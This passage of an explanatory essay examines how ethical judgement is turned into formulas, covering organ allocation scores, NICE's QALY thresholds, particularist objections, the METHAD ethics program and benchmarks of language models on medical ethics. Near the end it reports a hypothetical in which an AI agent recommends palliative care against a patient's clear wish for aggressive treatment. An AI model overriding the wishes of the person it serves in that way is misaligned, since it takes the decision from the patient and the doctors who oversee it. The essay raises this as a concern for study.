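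An earlier correction shows the procedure working better. The 2023 score removed a priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor, and Sinha recalls that fewer type O patients got transplants than the simulations had predicted. OPTN raised their points that September, about six months after the score took effect. Consultation beforehand might not have caught the problem, but OPTN was counting transplants by blood type and could change the points.

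The same approach has stalled for kidneys. According to the minutes of its kidney committee (OPTN, 2025), OPTN had to pause all new work on continuous distribution in July 2025 because HRSA wanted it to deal with out-of-sequence offers first. One member objected that OPTN could have done both at once. OPTN (2025) still listed the project as paused that November, and HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency was reviewing draft proposals on out-of-sequence offers in January. Kidney patients remain under older rules that rely more on categories, such as matching the top 20% of kidneys with the 20% of patients expected to live longest after a transplant.

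### The price of a quality-adjusted life year

Britain's National Health Service faces a similar problem with money, and it uses QALYs to compare treatments for very different illnesses. The quality score in a QALY can come from a time trade-off question. Researchers ask someone to imagine living for 10 years with a certain condition and then dying. They then vary the length of a shorter life in full health until she finds the two equally good. If she finds 7 years in full health as good as 10 with the condition, the condition scores 7/10, or 0.7.

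The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which medicines the NHS in England should pay for, explains that patients fill in the EQ-5D questionnaire and a table of scores, called a value set, turns their answers into one number. The value set reflects how the public, rather than each patient, rates different states of health.

Suppose a new medicine raises patients' quality of life from 0.7 to 0.9 for 10 years but does not lengthen their lives. They gain 9 − 7 = 2 QALYs. If the medicine costs £64,000 more than existing treatment, the cost is £64,000 / 2 = £32,000 per QALY.

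Until April 2026, that would probably have been too much. NICE's usual range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), NICE did not consider a medicine cost-effective above £30,000. NICE has confirmed that the range is now £25,000 to £35,000, so it could now find the invented medicine cost-effective. NICE says it uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 for some treatments for ultra-rare diseases, partly because companies find it hard to gather evidence on so few patients.

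The government announced the new range on 1 December 2025, and NICE did not choose it. NICE (2025) said the aim was to improve the operating environment for drug companies in the UK. In *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, a critical article, the health economist Rhiannon Tudor Edwards (2026) describes the change as part of a deal with the United States to avoid tariffs. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gives ministers a limited power to set the threshold and removes NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that follow from the ministers' decision.

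Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, defended the arrangement in a NICE statement, saying it was right for the government to decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health and medicines. Voters can remove ministers but not the members of a NICE committee. NICE already recommends about 70 medicines or uses of medicines a year, and it expects the higher range to let it approve three to five more. The drug industry estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

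But the threshold also affects patients whose treatment the NHS can no longer afford. Edwards puts the cost of the American deal at about £3 billion and cites research from York University suggesting that the same money could produce 618,000 QALYs if spent on preventing illness. That is about £4,900 per QALY, and roughly three times as many QALYs as the money would produce through treatment. On these figures, the £35,000 that buys one QALY from a medicine at the top of the new range would buy more than two from ordinary treatment. NICE says its committees must still consider the care that a new medicine displaces, but they now do so at the higher threshold.

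Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, argued that a politically chosen threshold could make cost-effectiveness calculations a show rather than a source of information. If the threshold is meant to reflect how much health the NHS loses elsewhere when it pays for a new medicine, ministers cannot choose that amount, because it is a matter of fact. They can properly accept the loss for the sake of industry or trade, but they should say so, because a patient who loses a service cannot challenge their reason if they publish only a number.

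### Value judgements inside technical choices

The medicine at £32,000 per QALY may still fail, because NICE is also changing its value set. The old set used data from the early 1990s. After a public consultation in April and May 2026, NICE confirmed on 27 August that it would adopt a newer one, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body.

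The best and worst states of health are closer together in the new value set, so a medicine that moves patients from a worse state to a better one gains fewer QALYs. An analysis for NICE of earlier decisions found that the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for medicines that did not affect how long people lived. If the invented medicine followed the average, its cost would rise from £32,000 to about £51,000 per QALY, far above the new range. NICE reported that cancer medicines, many of which extend life, became more cost-effective in the same analysis.

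So a change that looks like routine maintenance of a questionnaire could matter more to some patients than the ministers' more prominent decision. The lung score has the same problem. Newspapers can easily report that distance now counts for 15% instead of 10%, but most of Ben's lead over Ana comes from the shape of the new distance scale. Even when a procedure makes every formula public, few people may be able to tell what the formulas do.

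Defenders can point out that these bodies do consult on technical matters. Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the proposal that OPTN put to the public, has about nine pages on the relative weights and about 17 on the scales that turn medical facts into points. NICE published estimates of how the new value set would affect costs, and an assessment of its effects on equality. Oddly, in the same spring that NICE asked the public about a change in the scoring of questionnaires, it lost its duty to consult on changes that follow from a new price for a year of healthy life. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, argues in *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* that removing consultation could weaken NICE's role in keeping the process ethical.

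Publishing a formula is probably not enough. If OPTN had shown how pairs of patients like Ana and Ben fared under the old and new rules, people without mathematical training could have seen what the change meant and objected. The 2021 online tool did something similar for the original score.

### The five-year limit in the British liver score

How far ahead a program looks is another technical choice with moral effects. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates organs in the UK, began to rank most adults who need a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score. A computer estimates how long the patient would live with the liver on offer and without it, counting only the next five years, and subtracts the second figure from the first. Patients with sudden liver failure are on a separate, super-urgent list.

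Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 60-year-old would live for 2 without and 4.3 with. The younger patient gains 1.7 years and the older one 2.3, so the older one gets the liver. Over a whole lifetime, the transplant might give the younger patient another 26 years and the older one another 10, but the score counts only the first five years, so young patients get no credit for the decades they might gain. They can also lose points because they often survive longer without a transplant.

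The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, believed patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In November 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published an analysis that traced the disadvantage to the five-year limit. The score was still in use at the time.

The limit can reasonably be defended because NHS Blood and Transplant can check a five-year forecast against the records of earlier patients, whereas a 40-year forecast would be partly guesswork, and treatment will have changed by then. The official aim was to give each liver to the person who would benefit most, and the score may do that well when benefit is measured over five years. But choosing five years also determines how much a young person's later life counts, and that would still be a moral choice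 if the statistical model were better.

A longer limit would not satisfy everyone either. The American lung score also estimates survival over the five years after a transplant, and it has drawn the opposite complaint. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital in Florida, told OPTN that counting long-term survival so heavily puts older patients at a disadvantage. Both complaints could be right, because a five-year limit is long enough to count against someone who will probably die in the fourth year but too short to help someone who would live for another 40.

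### Whether QALYs undervalue disabled people

Suppose two people will die without a treatment that costs £280,000 per person and would give each of them 10 more years. One would live in full health, and the other has a long-term disability that scores 0.7 in the value set. Treatment gains 10 QALYs for the first person, at £28,000 each, but only 7 for the second, at £40,000 each. Treating the second person seems to be a worse use of money only because she is disabled, although she may want to live just as much.

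NICE decides whether the NHS should offer a medicine to everyone with a certain condition, rather than comparing individual patients in this way, so a disabled patient and her neighbour with the same cancer have access to the same drug. The objection is stronger for a medicine whose users nearly all have the disability, because the low score then reduces the value assigned to keeping any of them alive. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people, from using QALYs of this kind as a threshold for coverage.

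One remedy would be to ask people who live with a disability to score it themselves, since people without one often underestimate how good life with it is. If they scored this one at 0.9, ten more years would be worth 9 QALYs and the cost would fall to about £31,000 per QALY. But a treatment that removed the disability would then gain only 0.1 QALYs a year instead of 0.3, and would look three times as expensive per QALY. The change would help disabled people who need life-saving treatment but hurt those who want treatment for the disability. NICE's new value set seems to involve the same trade-off.

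This is a difficulty with the QALY itself, and consultation cannot remove it while one score has to serve both purposes. A public body can still reduce the effect by making exceptions. NICE can accept a higher price for treatments for conditions linked to serious health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Each exception is another value judgement, but people can see it and argue about it, which they couldn't do if NICE had quietly adjusted a quality score.

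### When a proper process gets the wrong answer

A board can follow every rule and still adopt an unjust weight. The Kidney Donor Profile Index, which OPTN uses to estimate the quality of a donated kidney, included race until a recent revision, but public authority did not make race a good variable. If a majority wanted to give fewer lungs to members of an unpopular religion, a flawless public consultation would not make that right.

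Supporters of the procedural view can accept this. They need only claim that a fair process gives people a reason to follow a number for now and a way to get it changed. Since nobody has an independent measure of how to weigh a year of life against a child's claim to go first, a process that lets people correct mistakes may be the best anyone can do. Supporters can also rule out some options from the start, as laws against discrimination do. But those limits cannot come from the process itself, because people need them to judge whether it is fair.

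Official numbers appeal to programmers because anyone can check whether software that ranks lung patients calculates the published score correctly. Programmers also have to update the software when the policy changes. A program that still gave distance a 10% weight in June 2026 would have offered Ana the lungs that the policy assigned to Ben.

A procedure can settle which number goes into the program, but the people who use the program also have to be willing and able to follow the result. OPTN had authorised the 2023 weights after years of work, and staff still skipped patients by making out-of-sequence offers, apparently in part because the official order was hard to carry out before the organs deteriorated.

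## The view that moral judgement cannot be reduced to variables

Some philosophers think no list of factors and weights can capture moral judgement. They accept that moral questions have right answers, but think people find them through skill in noticing what matters in a particular situation. On this view, even if doctors, patients and philosophers agreed about every past case, giving a programmer perfect labels, she still could not write a program that reliably decides the next case.

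### Knowledge that nobody can write down as rules

The philosopher John McDowell argued for this view in his 1979 article "Virtue and Reason". In his account, a kind person reliably sees what a situation requires of her, and this is a form of knowledge. If she tried to write that knowledge down as rules, she would eventually meet a case where following them mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because the rules never contained everything she knew.

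Suppose a doctor's rule is to tell patients how long they are likely to live unless they ask not to know. Then a patient who has asked not to know mentions that he is selling his house to pay for a treatment abroad that cannot help him. The doctor can add another exception, but only after she has judged for herself that the rule gives the wrong answer.

McDowell argued that consistent moral judgements do not prove that the person making them is following a complete rule, even unknowingly. He used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000 but then writes 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil could misunderstand any explanation. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, consistency depends on a shared sense of what counts as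 going on in the same way. However, calculators add 2 reliably, and consistent moral judgements do not prove that there is no complete rule behind them.

McDowell's argument is more damaging to programs whose rules are written in advance than to programs that learn from examples, since people presumably learn to be kind from examples too. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people who learn a moral word from a limited number of cases, and can then apply it to new ones, must have picked up some pattern. A large enough network might pick up the same pattern even if nobody could state it. McDowell's supporters can answer that people understand the examples because of the needs, fears and way of life they share. A program that has never been ill or afraid might learn a different pattern that fits the same examples.

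### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy's argument in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) bears more directly on weights. He claims that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but perhaps not if the friend stole it from a library.

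Suppose two drugs relieve a dying patient's pain equally well, but only one makes her drowsy. If she is frightened and longs to sleep, drowsiness is a reason to choose that drug. If her daughter is flying in that evening to say goodbye, it is a reason to choose the other. A program with a fixed weight for drowsiness will be wrong in one of these situations, because the first needs a positive weight and the second a negative one. If it trains on equal numbers of both, it will probably settle on a weight near zero and almost ignore drowsiness, even though it matters in both situations.

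A separate variable for the daughter's visit does not help. It adds the same amount to the scores of both drugs, so it can't change which score is higher. The programmer needs an interaction, which is a term that applies only when two variables occur together. Let D be 1 if the drug causes drowsiness and V be 1 if the daughter is visiting, with each variable 0 otherwise. One formula that works is

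score = D − 2 × D × V

| Situation | Score of the drug that causes drowsiness | Score of the other drug |
|---|---|---|
| No visit, and the patient wants to sleep | 1 | 0 |
| Her daughter is coming to say goodbye | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

A programmer who knows which interactions to include can therefore answer Dancy. But suppose the patient dreads the visit because her daughter is coming to press her to change her will. Drowsiness may then count in the drug's favour again, and the formula needs a term that combines three variables. METHAD learned from only 69 cases, but its form has 20 questions, which make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If each question had a yes-or-no answer, there would be more than a million possible combinations of answers.

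A defender of principles would say that drowsiness was the wrong variable. The right one is whether the drug gives the patient the evening she wants, which always counts in the drug's favour. Beauchamp and Childress's principles are meant to work this way. Another principle can outweigh respect for autonomy, but it cannot make a patient's wish a reason to ignore her.

Dancy thinks that even such general features can count for an act in one case and against it in another, or not count at all. Suppose a man wants his doctor to hide from his wife that he may have given her a serious infection. A follower of Dancy could say that his wish is no reason for secrecy, while a principlist would say that it is a weak reason, far outweighed by the danger to his wife. Both would tell the wife, so a programmer could not work out from their decisions which of them is right, and might not need to know.

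Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another and still follow a complete set of rules, as in the formula above. To rule out every program, Dancy would also have to show that nobody could finish the list of features that might matter. The daughter and the will make this plausible, but they don't show how often a missing feature would change the right decision. If it happened in one case in a thousand, a program with a short list might still give better advice than a tired doctor.

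### How ethicists work at the bedside

People who advise hospitals on ethics rarely derive their answers from a theory. Felder and Magnus (2022) deny in *A Rejection of "Applied Ethics"* that people apply principles "in any straightforward sense" when they solve moral problems. A participant in medical ethics discussions recalls, in an undated account on the American Humanist Association's website, that the discussions focused increasingly on the facts of each case, until talk of theories and principles felt "a bit too precious".

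Casuistry turns this into a method. The ethicist starts from cases with settled answers and asks which of them the new case most resembles. Suppose a 16-year-old girl refuses a blood transfusion. The ethicist can compare her with a competent adult, whose refusal doctors must respect, and with a small child whose parents refuse blood for her, where doctors usually ask a court to allow the transfusion. The ethicist asks why the adult's refusal is binding. If the reason is that the adult has had time to test her beliefs against other people's, the ethicist then asks how far this is true of the girl. A form with "age: 16" and "capacity: moderate" shows roughly where the girl falls between the two cases but leaves out the comparison that makes her age matter.

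Casuistry is probably the easiest bedside method to imitate, because a program can search a database for similar cases. But the search needs a measure of similarity, so somebody again has to choose weights, for example by deciding whether a two-year difference in age matters more than a difference in how long the patients have held their beliefs.

In narrative ethics, the ethicist asks the patient how she came to this point, who else is part of her story and what ending she could accept. Two 70-year-olds with full capacity might both refuse dialysis and give identical answers on a form. One may have discussed her death with her family for a year, while the other decided the morning after her husband's funeral. A programmer could add a field for bereavement, but only if she thought of it beforehand. NIB's *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2024) collects personal stories about ethics consultations,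 with commentaries on what can be learned from them and on what people who request a consultation say about the experience.

Stories can also mislead, because a patient who tells hers well may win more sympathy than one who can barely explain himself, whereas both would fill in the same fields on a form.

Care ethics grew out of feminist work by the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the 1980s. It begins with the fact that people depend on one another. At the bedside, that means asking who will look after the patient when she goes home, what burden this will place on them and whether she feels listened to. It also casts doubt on the idea that her wish is an input ready to be recorded, because the staff's behaviour can help produce it. A bleeding patient who refuses a transfusion when a hurried stranger offers it may give a different answer, or the same answer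 for clearer reasons, to a nurse who sits down and asks what worries her.

A hospital that pays most attention to relationships may neglect patients like Mr T, who had no family or friends.

### Published objections to ethics programs

*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides. Searches in September 2022 found 44 publications, including 20 commentaries and only one report of empirical research. The publications discussed five programs, of which only METHAD had been built. The review grouped most of the arguments under the four principles.

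| Principle | Reasons for using such programs | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | They might predict an incapacitated patient's wishes better than relatives do | They might reduce a patient's wishes to statistics about similar people |
| Beneficence | They could support small hospitals that have no ethics service | They can fail in individual cases, and they lack empathy and a grasp of context |
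| Non-maleficence | They could relieve the stress on relatives who have to decide | They could add to that stress by contradicting relatives, and doctors might lose ethical sensitivity |
| Justice | They might reduce bias in choosing patients for treatment | They might repeat old biases, or hospitals might adjust them to suit a budget |

The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so an objection can be common in this literature without being good. They also found almost nothing about how doctors and programs would work together, which matters a lot if the program only gives advice.

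Several of the publications were replies to METHAD. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou came close to McDowell's view when they wrote that ethical deliberation is "unlikely to be successfully reduced to a set of equations". They also called METHAD a classic example of "technical sweetness", because they thought its designers had built it without first considering what good or harm it could do. *Disproof of Concept* (Pilkington and Binkley, 2022), also cited in the review, objects that such programs may rest on wrong assumptions or too little data. Adding more cases would correct the lack of data but not the assumption that a form can record everything that matters.

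In *An All-Too-Human Enterprise*, Tod Chambers (2022) considered whether it matters how a program reaches its answer. A patient with mysterious symptoms may care only that the diagnosis is right, and Chambers asked whether moral problems are different. One difference is that a hospital owes a patient an explanation when it overrides her wishes, and a score of 0.65 gives her much less to dispute than a reason would.

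In Discover's interview *The Ethics Equation* (2022), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt similarly distinguished following an ethical rule from reasoning ethically. Suppose people agree, after discussion, that one should produce the greatest benefit for the greatest number. Engineers can build a program that follows this rule, but Mittelstadt would not say that the program reasons ethically. In his view, the ethical reasoning took place when people offered each other reasons and evidence for the rule. He also described a program whose rules were drawn from crowds of people. It approved of almost anything, even genocide, if the user added that the action would produce the greatest happiness.

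Mittelstadt said this in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Language models now offer reasons, respond to objections and sometimes change their answers, which is, at least outwardly, what he thought programs could not do. His distinction is still relevant because the reasons a model gives may have played no part in producing its answer.

### Programs that only advise

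If a person makes the final decision, a program may not need to capture everything a good doctor knows. A surgical checklist contains very little of what a surgeon knows, but it can still remind her of something she forgot. A program could also provide advice in places that have no ethicist. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* raises concerns about such programs, but notes that even a small ethics service has to recruit, pay and manage specialised staff.

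This is a good reply to McDowell and Dancy as long as the doctor can tell when the advice is wrong. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that mistaken beliefs about human oversight can make flawed programs look legitimate. Some publications in the review also raise the concern that doctors who rely on a program will get less practice with difficult cases. If McDowell is right, such practice is how doctors learn to notice what a rule leaves out, so a widely used program could gradually weaken the main protection against its mistakes.

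The reply also does not apply to programs that act without supervision. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) expect that language models may soon take part in medical decisions with little or no human oversight, and warn that "performance must not be mistaken for competence". They imagine a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who clearly wants aggressive treatment. The program recommends palliative care instead, because further treatment would be toxic and barely extend his life.

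Their remedies include a separate module that reviews the ethics of each decision and records the trade-offs. They also set conditions under which a person must step in, such as before an irreversible treatment. They have not tested this design. A reviewing module that uses the same kind of language model might well miss the same things.

### Cases described in ordinary prose

Language models allow a different answer to Dancy, because a doctor can describe the case to them in her own words. She can write that the daughter is flying in tonight and that the patient dreads seeing her, although no programmer foresaw either fact. The model still converts the words into numbers, but the effect of each word depends on the words around it. Drowsiness therefore has no fixed weight, and Dancy's argument against fixed weights hardly applies.

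McDowell's argument holds up better, because the doctor decides what to write, and she won't mention the patient's dread if she hasn't noticed it. Doctors use much of their moral skill before anyone opens the program. A hospital that chose a chatbot would also give up METHAD's main attraction, that an ethicist can inspect its links. Meier also found that chatbots and METHAD make different kinds of mistakes, so a chatbot isn't safer overall just because it handles prose better.

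### Comparing language models with ethicists

In the 2024 paper *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, an expert panel judged GPT-4's answers to ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 could identify the key issues but misapplied some principles and struggled with relationships and context, which narrative and care ethics emphasise. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* reports a similar conclusion from a study of five chatbots, though it used only three scenarios.

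Some newer tests compare AI models' ethical verdicts with people's. Sokol (2026), in *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics*, reports that ChatGPT scored 43 out of 44 on his honesty test for clinicians in 2025, above the average for third-year medical students and for medico-legal advisers. He has since tested freely available models on professional boundaries, using correct answers set by four professors of medical ethics who are also doctors. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, put 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to several models and a panel of physicians, who did not see each other's answers.

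A high score on such a test shows that a model can reach verdicts that experts approve of, but not how it reached them. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* examines how far models agree by putting 60 dilemmas to five main models, including GPT-5, three times each. Even perfect agreement would not show that the models are right, since they may have learned from much the same texts.

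*PrinciplismQA* gives more credit for the reasons in an answer. It has 2,182 multiple-choice questions from textbooks and 1,466 dilemmas based on case discussions in the AMA Journal of Ethics. For each dilemma, language models extracted key points from the experts' published commentary, and a panel of doctors and medical postgraduates checked them. Another model then gives the answer one mark for each point it covers fully and half a mark for each it covers partly. An answer that covers two of four points fully and one partly scores 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%.

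| Model | Textbook questions | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 74.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.5% | 40.1% |

These models differ by less than 10 percentage points on the textbook questions but by about 40 on the dilemmas, so knowing the principles is not enough to discuss a case well. The best model, o3, did better on the dilemmas than on the textbook questions, which suggests that language models can do more than recite ethics. But the marks are mostly for mentioning what the experts mentioned, so an answer that covered nearly every consideration but weighed them badly could still score quite highly. The cases and commentaries are also on a public website, and several developers do not disclose their training data, so some models may have been trained on the experts' answers.

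Other researchers tested whether models follow rules that a society has already written down. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) put 986 questions about Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics to eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. All eight were poor at citing the relevant rules and at expressing empathy, and the researchers considered them unsafe for counselling patients on their own. This task is closer to what Mittelstadt called following an agreed rule, but the models still had trouble with it. The models tested were already old by 2026, and newer ones may do better.

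Altering familiar cases provides the most informative evidence about reasoning. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tested large language models on altered puzzles and medical dilemmas in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025). In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025), they report that the models often gave the "expected" answer rather than adapting to the specifics of the case. A model trained on many accounts of parents refusing blood for a child might advise doctors to override the parents even when they have agreed to the transfusion. A person who understood why the refusal mattered would probably make this mistake only by reading carelessly.

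Researchers could test Dancy's point with pairs of cases that differ in one detail. The advice about the drowsy patient should change if she dreads her daughter's visit instead of looking forward to it, and should stay the same if only the daughter's name changes. A model that gave the right advice on hundreds of new pairs would be responding to the right reasons, at least in its behaviour. Doctors should take the same test, because a model that misses one change in ten may still miss fewer than they do.

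## How the choice of ethical framework changes what can be built

A programmer can write three quite different programs to handle the refused transfusion, depending on the ethical framework. A utilitarian program adds up the good and bad results of each option and picks the option with the highest total. A duty-based program checks rules in order, and a principlist program balances weighted factors. The three programs need different information about the same patient and go wrong in different cases. Frameworks that rule out fixed variables don't lead to any of these programs.

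### Adding up the results

A utilitarian program needs estimates of how each option would affect the welfare of everyone concerned and how likely each effect is. Suppose the bleeding patient has a 95% chance of surviving with a transfusion and would then live another 40 years. At a quality of life of 0.9, the transfusion would be worth 0.95 × 40 × 0.9 = 34.2 QALYs. If the distress of being treated by force lowered her quality of life to 0.6 for the rest of her life, the total would still be 22.8, compared with 0 if she died, so the program would recommend forcing her.

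Effects on other people could reverse this recommendation. If news of the forced transfusion led 1,000 people to avoid hospitals, and each lost an average of 0.03 QALYs, the total loss would be 30 QALYs and the program would recommend accepting her refusal. If only 500 people stayed away, the loss would be 15 QALYs and the program would recommend force again. Trials can supply the 95%, and questionnaires can supply the quality scores, but nobody has measured how many people one forced transfusion would frighten away. The program's recommendation therefore depends on its least reliable number, even though most ethicists agree about the case.

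The utilitarian program would also give a different answer if the staff could keep the transfusion secret, since nobody would then avoid the hospital. This is the typical failure of a utilitarian program, which protects a patient's right to refuse only when doing so maximises total welfare.

Many utilitarians would not want this program either. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging actions, and did not expect people to calculate every decision with it. Rule utilitarians ask which general rules would have the best results, and "respect the refusals of capable adults" is a strong candidate. A programmer who agreed would code that rule, and the program would look just like a duty-based one. So a moral theory can justify a program without determining how it calculates.

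Adding up results also leaves open how to treat risk. In one of Stenseke's examples, an action has an 80% chance of a result worth 4 and a 20% chance of a result worth −2, which averages 2.8. A program that maximises the average would choose this action over a certain gain of 1, while a program that compares worst possible results would choose the certain gain. The two programs take about the same time to run but would give opposite advice to a patient considering a risky operation.

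### Checking rules in order

A duty-based program could work through a short list and stop at the first rule that applies.

1. If an adult with capacity refuses the treatment, withhold it.
2. If she lacks capacity but left a valid refusal that covers this treatment, withhold it.
3. If she lacks capacity and left no such refusal, give the treatment if it is in her best interests.
4. In any other case, ask a person.

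Rule 1 decides the bleeding patient's case. The program needs her age, capacity and refusal, and the size of the medical benefit makes no difference. The program needs no training cases, because its rules come from the law and professional guidance.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys programs that check proposed actions against constraints in this way. Their main advantage is that, if the check works, the program will never take a forbidden action. It can also report which constraint blocked the action. However, the program checks only what is in the record. If an assessor mistakenly enters "capacity: yes" for a delirious patient, the program will treat her as having capacity and let her die.

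Rule-based programs typically fail when a case falls outside the rules or when two rules conflict. Suppose a patient has signed a form refusing blood, but then tells a nurse to do whatever it takes to keep her alive. A program with one rule for written refusals and another for spoken requests would have conflicting instructions. Nallur reports that researchers who built an early program from formal logic found that even simple contradictions made its behaviour hard to guarantee. Another group, working on autonomous aircraft, designed its program to choose the plan that broke the fewest ethical rules if every plan broke at least one. In a hospital, someone would first have to decide whether breaking one serious rule is better than breaking two minor ones.

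Some duties are also hard to turn into rules. Nallur gives the example of proportionality in war, which requires an attack's harm to be proportionate to its military aim. No known program can judge this. "Best interests" in rule 3 is similar, because a doctor applying it has to weigh length of life, pain and the patient's known wishes. Whoever programs rule 3 will probably end up building a weighted score into it.

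### Balancing weighted factors

A principlist program such as METHAD combines weighted ratings of benefit, harm and autonomy. It can use answers between yes and no, and it doesn't need to predict how strangers will react. But it needs past decisions or experts to set its weights.

Its recommendation for the bleeding patient depends on those weights. A larger weight on autonomy would correct METHAD's early mistake about competent refusals. But the same weight applies to every other patient, including those the programmer never considered, which is where principlist programs typically go wrong.

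### Why a weight makes a poor veto

A simplified score shows the problem. It is not METHAD's own network, which has more steps and uses curves. Let the benefit of a treatment run from 0 to 1, and let the patient's capacity run from 0 to 1 as well. When she refuses,

score = benefit − w × capacity

where w is the weight of a refusal. The program treats her if the score is above 0.

Suppose the programmer wants a fully capable patient's refusal to always outweigh the benefit of treatment. The patient's capacity is 1 and the benefit is never more than 1, so any weight above 1 will do. The programmer chooses 1.2 to be safe, and that weight also determines when a less capable patient's refusal outweighs the benefit.

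| Patient's capacity | Value of her refusal | When the program treats her anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.20 | Never |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | If the benefit is above 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | If the benefit is above 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | If the benefit is above 0.24 |

A half-capable patient's refusal now outweighs any treatment with a benefit below 0.6. If a confused man with pneumonia refuses antibiotics with a benefit of 0.55, the program leaves him untreated. This is an unintended effect of a number that the programmer picked to protect fully capable patients.

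Changing the weight does not solve the problem. Suppose the ethics committee thinks that a half-capable patient's refusal should give way whenever the benefit is above 0.3. That requires a weight of 0.6, but any benefit above 0.6 would then override a fully capable patient's refusal, and doctors would transfuse the bleeding patient by force. A single weight sets both thresholds, even though they are separate moral questions.

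Under this score, a patient also needs more capacity to refuse a larger benefit. With a weight of 1.2, her refusal wins if her capacity is at least benefit / 1.2, so she needs 0.25 to refuse a benefit of 0.3 and 0.75 to refuse a benefit of 0.9. Some ethicists defend a sliding scale of this kind because a mistaken refusal does more harm when the benefit is large. But they would want to debate how steep the scale should be, and here the steepness is a side effect of the weight.

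The programmer could replace the straight line with a curve. If the refusal counts as 1.2 × capacity⁴, a refusal from a fully capable patient still counts as 1.2, but one from a half-capable patient counts as only 0.075. This separates the two questions, though somebody must choose the whole curve. A steeper curve behaves more like a yes-or-no test.

If benefit has no upper limit, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite weight given to a patient's refusal, so the patient has no veto. Suppose the program measures benefit in years of life and counts a fully capable refusal as 45 years. It would respect the refusal of a 60-year-old who would gain 25 years from treatment, but override that of a 20-year-old who would gain 60. A weight of 100 protects both patients, but it can still be outweighed if the program also counts benefits to their children and other relatives. An infinite weight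 doesn't help either, because a patient with a capacity of 0.01 could then veto anything.

### Putting the constraint first

A program that checks the constraint before it calculates avoids these problems. If the patient is capable and refuses, the program withholds the treatment and stops. Otherwise, it calculates the weighted score. The committee can now use its preferred weight of 0.6 for patients who lack full capacity, because the bleeding patient's case is settled before any score is calculated.

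A rule that lets patients with capacity refuse any treatment needs a yes-or-no test of capacity. If the cutoff is 0.8, a patient who scores 0.81 can refuse any treatment, while the refusal of a patient who scores 0.79 is only one factor among several. The difference between them may be smaller than the error in the assessment. This is a weakness, but hospitals already record capacity as yes or no, so someone has to draw that line even without the program.

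Some principlists might still prefer the weighted score. Meier and colleagues accept that preventing significant harm can sometimes justify overriding a patient's decision, but a strict constraint allows only the exceptions that the programmer wrote into it. That limit is hardly a problem when a capable adult refuses blood, because the law allows no exceptions either. It matters more for duties that people regard as serious but not absolute, such as keeping a patient's secrets.

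*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) offers a general way to combine the two approaches. Its program, the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), sorts values into ranked layers. It compares actions on the top layer first and uses a lower layer only to break ties, so no amount of a lower value can outweigh a higher one. Values in the same layer can have weights. With "respect for a capable refusal" alone in the top layer, the program would never transfuse the bleeding patient, even if benefit had no upper limit.

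Badea illustrates the layers with Hal, a diabetic who will die without insulin and could take some from Carla's house without asking. Carla has diabetes too. If Hal puts his own life in a higher layer than hers, the program recommends taking the insulin. If he puts both lives in the top layer, the benefit to him and the danger to her cancel out. The result then depends on the next layer down, which contains Carla's property rights, and the program recommends leaving the insulin. Badea also suggests running the program in reverse, starting from the verdict people want and finding which layers produce it. An ethics committee could use this to discover what its past decisions imply.

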